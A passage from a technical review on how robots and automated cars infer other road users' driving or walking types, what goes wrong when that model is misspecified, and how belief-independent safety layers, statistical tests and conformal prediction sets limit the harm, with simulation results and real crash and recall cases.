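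These results have two limits for a robot among strangers. The check requires the partner's true type, so a designer can run it in advance on particular partner models, but the robot can't run it on someone it has just met. The analysis also gives the agent a payoff of 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else, so a clash doesn't lower the payoff unless it stops the agent from finishing. A designer can get around this by treating a clash as a state from which the task can't be completed. The third guarantee would then mean that the robot is as likely to get across without a clash as a robot that knows its partner's type.

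### Wrong driver models on a simulated freeway

Sunberg and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong type when a car has to make three lane changes to the left on a freeway as quickly as possible. They compared a planner that knew each driver's true parameters with one whose type set contained only a "normal" driver, and so was misspecified for almost every car on the road. They ran 500 simulations at each of six penalties for hard braking, which they defined as any car slowing at more than 4 m/s².

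In the scenario where drivers' traits were independent of each other, knowing the true parameters halved either the time or the hard braking:

| What the designer holds fixed | Every driver treated as normal | True parameters known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hard brakes per episode | About 18 s to reach the lane | About 9 s |
| 10 s to reach the lane | About 0.8 hard brakes | About 0.4 |

The wrong model therefore adds either 9 seconds or 0.40 hard brakes per episode, but not both, depending on how the designer sets the penalty. The braking count includes the other cars, so drivers who had no part in choosing the model do some of the extra braking.

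A car that has to infer the types can recover some of this loss. When the traits were independent, planning over beliefs recovered about half of it, while a planner that treated the most likely type as certain did little better than the one that assumed normal drivers. Both methods recovered all of the loss when a single number for aggressiveness set every trait, and most of it when the correlation between traits was 0.75.

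Correlation between a driver's traits helps the planner because it can infer the other traits from speed, which is easy to observe. If the traits are independent, every preferred gap to the car ahead from 1 to 2 seconds is equally likely, even for a driver at 38.9 m/s, the top of the speed range. The planner then has to wait for a situation that reveals the preferred gap, and it may already have started to merge by then.

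### Safety and success in 5,000 runs

The later study by Sunberg and Kochenderfer used a stricter test. The car succeeded only if it reached the left lane within 1,000 metres. An episode counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or slowed below 15 m/s. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each planner and penalty, ten times as many as before.

Two of the planners did not infer drivers' styles. One treated every driver as normal, and it often reached the lane but caused many unsafe episodes. The other, which assumed each driver's style was drawn anew at every step, could be very safe but never succeeded more than 80% of the time. Compared with these two, planning over beliefs typically either halved the rate of unsafe episodes or raised the success rate by half.

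With correlated traits, a much simpler method, planning for the average type under the belief, came close to the planner with perfect knowledge. With independent traits, averaging the value of each action over the types did better than planning for the average type, and full planning over beliefs did better still, though a large gap to perfect knowledge remained. A designer therefore needs to know how strongly traits are correlated in real drivers before deciding how much computation to use, and neither study measured that.

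Greater caution did not reliably make up for a wrong model. When traits were partly correlated, raising the penalty for unsafe events did not steadily reduce the share of unsafe episodes for the planner that assumed normal drivers. The researchers' explanation is that a more cautious car takes longer to reach its lane, which leaves more time for events that its model cannot predict. The braking data support this, since hard brakes per kilometre fell as the penalty rose, but the car drove more kilometres.

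### Too narrow a range and too wide a range

Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested what happens when drivers vary more or less than the planner assumes. The planner always assumed that drivers wanted a gap of 1 to 2 seconds to the car ahead, with similar ranges for the other traits. The true range was 0.5 to 2.5 seconds in the most varied test and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds in the least varied.

When the true range of driver parameters was wider than the planner assumed, success fell substantially, both in absolute terms and relative to a planner that knew every driver's parameters. When it was narrower, the planner lost almost nothing. The researchers therefore recommend assuming a wider range than the designer expects.

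The likely reason is that evidence can only narrow the range of values a planner considers possible. A planner that allows for gaps from 1 to 2 seconds can learn that everyone in front of it keeps about 1.5 seconds, but it can't learn that someone keeps 0.5, because it gives that value a probability of zero. It will settle on 1 second instead and predict more room than it gets.

Mistakes about how traits were correlated were less serious. Planners that assumed fully correlated or fully independent traits lost performance only gradually as the true correlation got further from their assumption.

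The simulations excluded crashes by design. The car always kept enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as physically possible, and the planner discarded any action that would lead to a crash. The simulated drivers always stopped in time too. Sunberg and Kochenderfer had found no suitable model of how drivers behave just before a collision, and they expected a real car to have a separate system for preventing crashes. Their results therefore show the effect of a wrong model when safeguards prevent every crash. They don't show how many of the extra hard brakes would have been collisions without those safeguards.

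The simulated drivers also followed the same equations that the planner used to predict them, so the planner could be wrong only about the parameters. Those equations come from research on traffic flow, and they don't model drivers who change plans halfway or fail to look. Widening the range of gaps and speeds would not help a planner handle either kind of driver.

### A distracted partner at the crossing

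Suppose one partner in 20 at the crossing is distracted. Distracted partners slow down as often as yielding ones, but only to read their phones, and then they walk into the robot's path. The remaining partners are half yielding and half insisting, as before. The robot's model includes only the yielding and insisting types and starts with even odds between them.

The danger is the probability that the partner will not let the robot through. Before any observation it is 0.475 for insisting partners plus 0.05 for distracted ones. After three slowdowns, the correct calculation is

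(0.475 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.7³) / (0.475 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.7³ + 0.475 × 0.7³) = 0.098

| Slowdowns seen | Danger according to the robot | True danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 9.5% |

The first slowdowns reduce the danger because they rule out most of the insisting partners. After that, almost all the remaining partners are either yielding or distracted, and both types are equally likely to slow down again. Further slowdowns therefore leave the danger at about 0.05/0.525, or 9.5%. The robot's estimate of the danger keeps falling by a factor of about 7 with each slowdown, so after three, the actual danger is more than 30 times the estimate.

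The robot cannot tell from its belief that it has inferred the wrong type. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, a belief ranks types only against the other types in the set, so a probability of 99.7% for "yielding" means only that "insisting" fits much worse. The robot also cannot tell from the partner's behaviour until it is too late, because a distracted partner does exactly what the robot expects of a yielding one until the partner walks on.

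The harm from this error depends on how heavily a clash counts. If a clash counts as 20 lost seconds, the robot should go whenever the danger is below 20%. The danger is below 20% after a single slowdown, so the robot makes the right choice, though for the wrong reason. If a clash counts as 400 lost seconds, the robot goes after three slowdowns, expecting to lose about 1.2 seconds on average, but it actually loses an average of 39, while waiting would have lost 4. Slowdowns alone never justify going if a clash counts as more than about 42 lost seconds.

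If the robot could add "distracted" to its type set, with the correct prior of 5%, it still couldn't tell a distracted partner from a yielding one. But it would know that the danger never drops below 9.5%, and with C = 400 it would always wait. The table gives the average loss per crossing, counting both delay and clashes, for a robot with three checks and C = 400.

| Types the robot considers | No partner is distracted | 5% are distracted |
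|---|---|---|
| Yielding and insisting | 3.5 s | 10.3 s |
| Yielding, insisting and distracted | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

The result is one-sided, as it was on the freeway. Leaving out distracted partners when they exist loses 6.3 seconds per crossing, nearly 13 times the half second lost by allowing for them when they don't. The rule that was slightly better than always waiting is now more than twice as bad, because clashes have risen from 0.05% of crossings to 1.8%.

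The comparison depends on C and on whether the designer thought of distraction. It also shows that a designer can't simply add every conceivable danger, because a robot that allows for enough kinds of partner who might walk on will always wait and gain nothing from inference.

### Mistaking errors for preferences

Many systems infer a partner's type to find out what the partner wants, such as how much a person minds letting a robot pass first. If the system is wrong about how people choose, it will also be wrong about what they want.

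The noisily rational model can run in reverse. If a person has two options and picks the first with frequency f, the implied difference in value between them is

d = ln(f / (1 − f)) / β

If β is 1, a partner who slows down at 70% of checks at the crossing seems to prefer slowing to holding speed by 0.85 seconds. If the partner's real β is 0.5, the true difference is 1.7 seconds. An error in β multiplies all the values the robot infers for a person by the same factor, so the robot can still tell which option the person prefers but misjudges how much they care. For example, if two people both prefer slowing by 1.7 seconds, the one with a β of 1 slows at 85% of checks and the one with a β of 0.5 at 70%. A robot that assumes a β of 1 for both will conclude that the more erratic person cares half as much.

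Errors that always push in one direction do more damage. Suppose someone slows down 90% of the time when they notice the robot. With β = 1, letting the robot through is worth 2.2 seconds more to them than going first. But they look up at only half of all crossings, and otherwise hold their speed, so the robot sees them slow 45% of the time. If it assumes that they always look, it infers a difference of −0.2 seconds and wrongly concludes that they slightly prefer to go first. More observations make the robot more certain of this wrong conclusion.

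As long as nothing changes, the false preference still correctly predicts that the person will slow 45% of the time. The error appears when the robot does something new. If it sounds a horn and the person looks up, the true chance that they slow is 90%, but the robot still predicts 45%. A robot designed to help people get what they want would start clearing the way for someone who would rather have let the robot through.

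In that case the robot is too cautious. The opposite error is more dangerous. A robot that doesn't know about the speed bump before the crossing will infer that drivers who brake for the bump are considerate, and will expect the same consideration at a crossing that has no bump.

A person who looks every time and slightly prefers to go first would slow 45% of the time, and so would a person who looks half the time and strongly prefers to yield. Records of when the person slowed therefore can't settle which explanation is right. The robot needs another kind of evidence, such as which way the person's head was turned. An observer faced the same problem with Khan and colleagues' two hesitant drivers, who misjudged each other's aims.

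### Collisions on real roads

Accident and recall records contain several collisions that followed a wrong expectation about another road user. Manufacturers wrote most of these records and describe the cause in a sentence or two. No company reports in them that its car had estimated a driver's type. The records show that wrong predictions can lead to collisions, but they are not direct evidence about type inference. They also can't show how often cars are too cautious or not cautious enough, because needless waiting doesn't lead to an accident or recall report.

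The case most like the crossing occurred in Mountain View, California, on February 14, 2016. A Google test car had to get around some sandbags, predicted that a city bus coming from behind would yield, and pulled out. Its left front struck the side of the bus. According to CBS News' *DMV*, the car was moving at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and nobody was hurt. Google accepted some of the responsibility. In a statement that The Robot Report reprinted, the company supposed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put. If so, each side acted on the order of passing it preferred, which is how players collide in Chicken.

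The car's test driver made the same mistake. According to the accident report in Live Science, the test driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed it would stop or slow down. The car and the bus made contact about three seconds later. The available accounts don't show whether the car misjudged the bus driver's type or only what that driver would do at that moment.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the reverse mistake. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving in Las Vegas when a passenger car approached its lane from the side. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered to the right. But the car stopped to let it pass, according to a Zoox statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. The two vehicles collided, but no one was injured. Zoox found that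 above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" when a vehicle pulled slowly out of a driveway and then stopped. It recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

At the crossing, mistaking a yielding partner for an insisting one wastes 4 seconds. Here the mistake caused a crash, because the robotaxi could not just wait. Slowing down would have made sense whatever the other car did, but steering right seems to have been safe only if that car kept moving. The error was in predicting one vehicle's path, but a system that infers types could fail in the same way if it became too sure of a type and chose an action that suits only that type.

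The cause is less clear in a case from 2026. In May, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes with one alleged minor injury, and raises the possibility of "inappropriate assertiveness". Some of the cars had changed lanes into vehicles beside them, and others had hit stationary objects. In August, the company recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". A car that expects others to make room would behave like this, but so would one that fails to detect them or misjudges the gap. We can't count this case as a wrong expectation about a partner unless the investigation finds one.

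Other recalls of automated cars addressed faults unrelated to partners. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, recalled software in 2026 because its cars could drive into flooded lanes (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) and freeway construction zones (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

An earlier Waymo recall involved a wrong prediction about another vehicle's motion, but not a wrong inference about a driver's type. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind mispredicted how the pickup would move and hit it. Nobody was driving the pickup, so there was no preference or driving style to infer.

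The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one. Such a towing arrangement is probably exceptionally rare, as Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says, but its rarity doesn't limit the damage once it occurs, because every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

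## Detecting a wrong model and limiting the harm

A robot with an incomplete set of types can be almost certain about its partner and still be wrong, as the robot at the crossing was about its distracted partner. A designer can try to make the robot detect that its model doesn't fit, or can limit the damage the robot does when the model is wrong.

### Why the belief gives no warning

Bayes' rule normalises over the types in the set, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if every type fits badly. Suppose the partner at the crossing stops, reverses a metre and stops again. A yielding driver does this at one check in 1,000 and an insisting driver at one in 100,000. If the robot starts from even odds, it then assigns a 99% probability to the driver yielding, even though the action was very unlikely for either type.

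The warning sign is a low probability for the observed action, which is lost when the robot divides by it to update its beliefs. Before the driver reversed, the robot gave reversing a probability of about 0.0005. But a low probability alone doesn't prove that the model is wrong. If a yielding driver slows at 70% of checks, even the most likely sequence of 20 checks has a probability of only 0.0008. The robot has to compare the probability it gave with how low a probability it should expect when its model is right.

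### Trust in the model as a hidden variable

The β of the noisily rational model can help a robot detect when that model is wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as the robot's confidence in its model instead of a measure of how rational the person is. When the person does something the model can't explain, their robot lowers β, which spreads out its predictions. It raises β when the person walks straight towards a known goal.

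The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it with Bayes' rule after each movement, as it would update a belief over types. Between updates, it shifts this belief slightly back towards equal probabilities, so old observations gradually lose weight.

Suppose the robot at the crossing has only a model of a partner that yields, and considers three values of β equally likely. The partner then keeps its speed at two checks in a row.

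| β | P(partner slows) | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The robot now puts the chance of a slowdown at the next check at 58%, down from 72%. With β fixed at 3, it would still put it at 93%. The estimate can't fall below 50%, because a β of zero makes both actions equally likely. The robot can therefore learn that its model is useless, but not that this partner nearly always holds speed. That is often enough for safety, since a robot that puts the chance of a clash at 50% will wait.

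Fisac and colleagues' robot is a small quadcopter that flies around a walking person. Its planner rejects any path on which the probability of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment, the same limit as at the crossing when a clash counts as 400 seconds. It also adds a margin for the furthest the quadcopter can stray from its planned path. Checking only the riskiest moment can understate a path's total risk. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments would pass, even though its total risk could be as high as 9%. The researchers argue that constant replanning makes up for this.

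Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05, which makes the quadcopter distrust its model, or at 10, which makes it trust the model completely.

| What the person does | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
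| Walks around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map | Largest when inferring β | Shortest when inferring β |
| Walks to two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when inferring β |

Making predictions vaguer does not always make a robot more cautious. In the coffee spill scenario, even the quadcopter that always used low confidence in its model came closer to the person than the adaptive one did. This may be because a very spread-out prediction puts little probability on any one spot, so a path close to the person can pass the 1% test.

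The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, so the robot has to do all the avoiding. This is reasonable for a slow quadcopter in a large room, where a person who steps aside only increases the distance between them. But replayed recordings can't show what happens when the person and the robot dodge in the same direction. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but the comparison comes from the replays.

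Lu and colleagues made the method fast enough for several people at once. Their robot simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor instead of calculating the probability of every position. It can update its predictions 125 times a second for one person, or about 11 times a second for five. It drove among people at up to 1.1 metres per second in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres.

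There were still near misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model predicts. People also often changed course because of the robot, an effect the model leaves out. The planner heavily penalises a path only when the collision probability reaches 10%, ten times Fisac and colleagues' limit. The experiments show that the method can run in real time among several people, but they included no comparison with a fixed β, so they add little evidence that the method is safer.

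### Testing the type set during the encounter

A low β means the partner's actions look fairly random to the robot. A statistical test can be more exact because it checks whether the partner's actions look like those the model would have produced. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a partner chooses among three actions, and the agent predicts the probability of each at every step. One of their scores divides the predicted probability of the action the partner took by that of the most likely action.

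| Step | Action taken | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.50 |

The agent can't reject its model outright, because the model allowed every action the partner took. But the average score over these five steps is 0.47. A correct model would average 0.81, and would average 0.47 or lower only about 0.3% of the time. An agent that rejects models at the 1% level would therefore reject this one.

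The full test replaces this exact calculation with simulation:

1. Use the current belief to combine all the types into one prediction. The agent can also test a single type.
2. After each real action, draw the actions that imaginary partners would have taken if the prediction were correct. Fifty imaginary partners are enough.
3. Score the real partner and the imaginary ones, using several scores together.
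4. Fit a curve to the imaginary partners' results, and reject the model if the real partner's result is too far out on the curve.

Albrecht and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half of them with a correct model. The partners chose actions at random, with probabilities that changed from step to step. Most versions of the test correctly classified the model as right or wrong at nearly every step, and the test took less than 10 milliseconds per step. A score based only on how often the partner took each action was very poor at detecting wrong models, because in the long run all these partners took each action about equally often.

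The test was less reliable with partners who reacted to the agent. It rarely rejected a correct model, but it missed many wrong ones because the agent's own habits exposed it to only part of the partner's behaviour. For example, an agent that always cooperates can't test its model of how the partner punishes a defection. The test caught more wrong models when the agent acted at random, but a car can't safely do that at a junction.

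Results averaged over 10,000 steps are also a poor guide to how the test performs in an encounter with only a few checks. A robot that expects a yielding partner to slow down 70% of the time has to see the partner hold its speed four times in a row before it can reject "yielding" at the 1% level. Because the robot repeats the test at every step, even a correct model will eventually fail it by chance.

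After a rejection, the agent can try a different set of types or fall back on a default plan, such as the one with the best worst case. At the crossing, that plan is to wait, so a false alarm wastes at most 4 seconds. A designer whose robot can wait safely could therefore use a looser limit than 1% and catch more wrong models. Albrecht and colleagues recommend combining the test with other evidence before drawing a conclusion.

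### Guarding against every type still in play

A robot can also keep its belief but use it only to exclude types whose probability falls below some limit. It then takes only actions that are safe with every remaining type. With a limit of 1%, the robot at the crossing can exclude "insisting" after three slowdowns.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tests a *safety filter* of this kind, a program that monitors a car's planned actions and overrides them when they could lead to an accident. A simulated car meets someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The filter guards against everything the person could do under any type not yet ruled out. In 1,000 trials with an opponent trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and finished its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored the belief about the person's type and always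 guarded against both, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

The second filter should have been safer because it guarded against more dangers. It may have fallen short because leaving the road also counted as unsafe, so a car that tried to avoid too many dangers could fail by swerving off the road. Both filters also rely on neural networks that only approximate the correct calculation.

The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to even. That alone should only make the car more careful, because both types stay above the limit. The danger comes when the filter stops guarding against what the person actually does. This happened in 475 of a separate set of 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 (71%) ended unsafely, compared with 0.5% of the rest.

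Hu's remedy is a second program that predicts from the starting situation whether the inference will fail. If it predicts a failure, the car hands control to the driver or to a more cautious filter. The program rejected about 5% of situations, and the number of unsafe trials per 20,000 fell from 438 to 107. The inference had failed in 101 of the remaining 107, so wrong exclusions still caused almost all the unsafe trials. The program learned from failures against one simulated opponent, so it may miss situations in which the inference would fail with a different kind of person.

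### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal prediction* doesn't require a list of types. A designer records how far a predictor's forecasts were from what people really did, then draws a region around each new forecast that is large enough to have contained most of those errors. With N recorded encounters and an allowed error rate α, the radius is the kth smallest error, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

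With 99 recorded encounters and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the bound is the 90th smallest forecast error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the next person will stay within 0.8 metres of the forecast with at least 90% probability. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, though the region around the forecast will then be large. It requires only that the new encounter comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

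The 90% guarantee is an average over everyone the robot meets. If 5% of partners are distracted, the region could fail for all of them and the guarantee would still hold. Lower error rates require much more data, with at least 99 encounters for a 1% error rate and about a million encounters for a rate of one in a million.

The guarantee can also fail because the robot's actions change how a person moves. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car. Recordings made without this reaction gave a region with a radius of about 0.54 metres. When the car used that radius to plan, the pedestrian moved differently, and the share of paths inside the region fell from the guaranteed 90% to almost zero.

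The method starts with a very large radius and reduces it in rounds. After each round, the car calculates the radius from new recordings and adds the largest change that its new plan could cause in the pedestrian's path. The radius settled at 0.78 metres, and the region kept its 90% coverage. To use this method with real people, a designer would need to know how strongly they can react to a change in the car's driving.

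Losing the guarantee doesn't always cause accidents. In the team's second simulation, with quadcopters trained to avoid each other, every method had no collisions. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies a related technique to a safety filter, which adjusts its caution to how uncertain the interaction is.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction sets to control a robot arm. Before each step, the robot plans that step followed by a complete stop. It executes the step only if, at every point in that plan, the arm can't touch the region where the person might be. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed, which also ends in a stop. The regions had 7.6 times less volume than regions based on the usual assumption that people can move at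 2 metres per second in any direction, so the arm has more room to work.

The researchers estimate that the probability of a dangerous failure is at most 0.95 in a million per hour, just under the limit of one in a million for a safety level commonly required of collaborative robots. But their estimate assumes that the person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, someone who works beside the arm all day would face about 26 times the risk.

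Thumm and colleagues also added an alarm for body positions unlike those in the training data. When it goes off, the robot uses its earlier prediction of where the person would be by now. Using the earlier prediction reduced interruptions by 24%, but it relies on that prediction still being good.

### A safety layer that ignores the belief

All these methods still depend on predicting what the partner will do over the next few seconds. A designer can add a layer that reacts to distance and speed, regardless of the robot's model of its partner.

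Many collaborative robots slow down near people, which makes their tasks take longer. In the packing task of *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, a real robot arm averaged 55% to 60% of its normal speed when it chose its next box at random, in a fixed order, or by which box was furthest from the person, and each task took about 25 to 27 seconds. When the robot learned to predict the slowdowns and chose boxes that avoided them, it averaged 74% of normal speed and took 18.6 seconds.

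Using predictions to choose tasks and a safety layer to control speed is a good way to divide the work. If the robot wrongly predicts that the person will stay away, it chooses a poor box and loses time, but the safety layer still slows it down. In a simulation, training the predictor on the wrong safety rules made tasks take 6% to 9% longer. The robot could likewise use its belief about a partner's type to decide which jobs to attempt, but not how close it can safely go.

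A layer can also veto individual actions. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) learns limits, such as a minimum distance of 0.48 metres, from driving logs and recordings of robots that people steered along pavements. Before the robot acts, the layer simulates the next five steps. If the action would break a limit while a person or vehicle is close, it substitutes the action that leaves the largest margin. The researchers added this layer to existing programs without retraining them.

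| Simulated task | Measure | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Navigation, first program | Ended in a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| | Reached the goal | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Navigation, second program | Ended in a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |
| | Reached the goal | 32.1% | 32.7% |

The navigation results come from 1,839 pairs of runs per program, so the large drop in collisions is unlikely to be chance. But preventing a collision rarely led to a successful run. With the layer, many robots got stuck or lost instead, and the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor success rose from 3% to 24% for the first program and from 38% to 62% for the second.

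No veto can prevent every collision. The layer removed 82% and 93% of the contacts in which the robot was moving forward with the person in front of it, but stopping doesn't help when someone walks into the robot from behind.

### Caution that freezes the robot

Soni and Fox's freezing robot made no progress because pedestrians learned to step in front of it. A robot can also freeze among people who would let it pass, because its predictions leave no free space. This happened to Lu and colleagues' robot when it met several people at once. They fixed it by assuming that people who are standing still won't suddenly move fast. That gives the robot room to drive, but its model no longer accounts for a person who steps out without warning.

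Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, describe the same problem for robots that treat prediction sets as forbidden areas. If the sets grow too large, no path meets all the conditions and the planner returns nothing. Their robot instead plans first and checks afterwards:

1. It widens the prediction sets when people leave them too often, and shrinks them when people rarely do.
2. It plans a path on which entering a set is undesirable but not forbidden, so there is always a plan.
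3. It checks the whole path against the sets and follows it only if it passes.
4. If the path fails, it checks a short list of simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or braking while turning.
5. If none of these passes either, it brakes and records that it had no action it could certify as safe.

The record matters because braking isn't always safe. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often the robot gets too close to someone, but they have to add to it every moment when the robot had no certified action or failed to track a person. The limit is also an average over a long run, so a robot that keeps its distance 95% of the time can still hit someone in the other 5%. The robot also widens its prediction sets only after a prediction has failed.

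Dense crowds remain difficult. In a simulated factory, Nukapotula and colleagues' full system kept about a metre from everyone when there were 10 pedestrians, but had around 2.5 collisions per run when there were 50. In a separate test with fewer people, one of five missions ended in a collision when the densest group left the robot without an acceptable plan in time. Waiting longer might not have helped, because people can walk into a robot that has nowhere to go.

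A more serious objection is that sudden caution makes a robot hard to predict. The two Zoox vehicles that braked harder than necessary were hit from behind, so a safety layer that always brakes can shift the danger to someone else. Slowing gradually as people come closer should surprise them less than driving at full speed until the layer intervenes. A small pilot by Bansal and colleagues suggested that people may also find a fixed rule about distance easier to learn than one that depends on the robot's current beliefs.

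The objection doesn't justify removing the safety layer, but it does favour using inference to avoid situations in which the layer has to act. Far more tasks were finished with Hu's filter once it could rule out types, and the packing robot saved a quarter of its time by working away from the person.

### The partner who raises no alarm

Detection fails with the distracted partner at the crossing, who slows as often as a yielding partner and then walks on. If the robot starts with equal belief in the three values of β above, three slowdowns raise its belief in the highest value from 33% to 62%, so its trust in the model grows just before the model fails. A statistical test does not detect the error either, because the partner has so far acted exactly as a yielding partner would. Excluding unlikely types also fails, because it removes "insisting" but leaves "yielding", which is also incorrect.

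Only a safety layer can still help, because it responds when the partner starts to walk, but it has to be very reliable. Suppose 5% of partners are distracted and a clash counts as a loss of 400 seconds. The robot that knows only two types then loses 10.3 seconds per crossing, compared with 4 for a robot that always waits. If the layer turns some clashes into stops that lose 4 seconds each, it has to prevent about 91% of clashes for the first robot to do as well as the second.

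Whether the safety layer can react in time depends mostly on speed. On a real robot, Nukapotula and colleagues measured a typical delay of 0.22 seconds between someone coming too close and the robot changing its course. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 22 centimetres in that time. With the same delay, a car at 15 metres per second travels more than 3 metres before it begins to brake. The layer therefore has to slow the robot on every approach, before the partner has done anything unusual, so the robot loses time even with partners who would have let it through.
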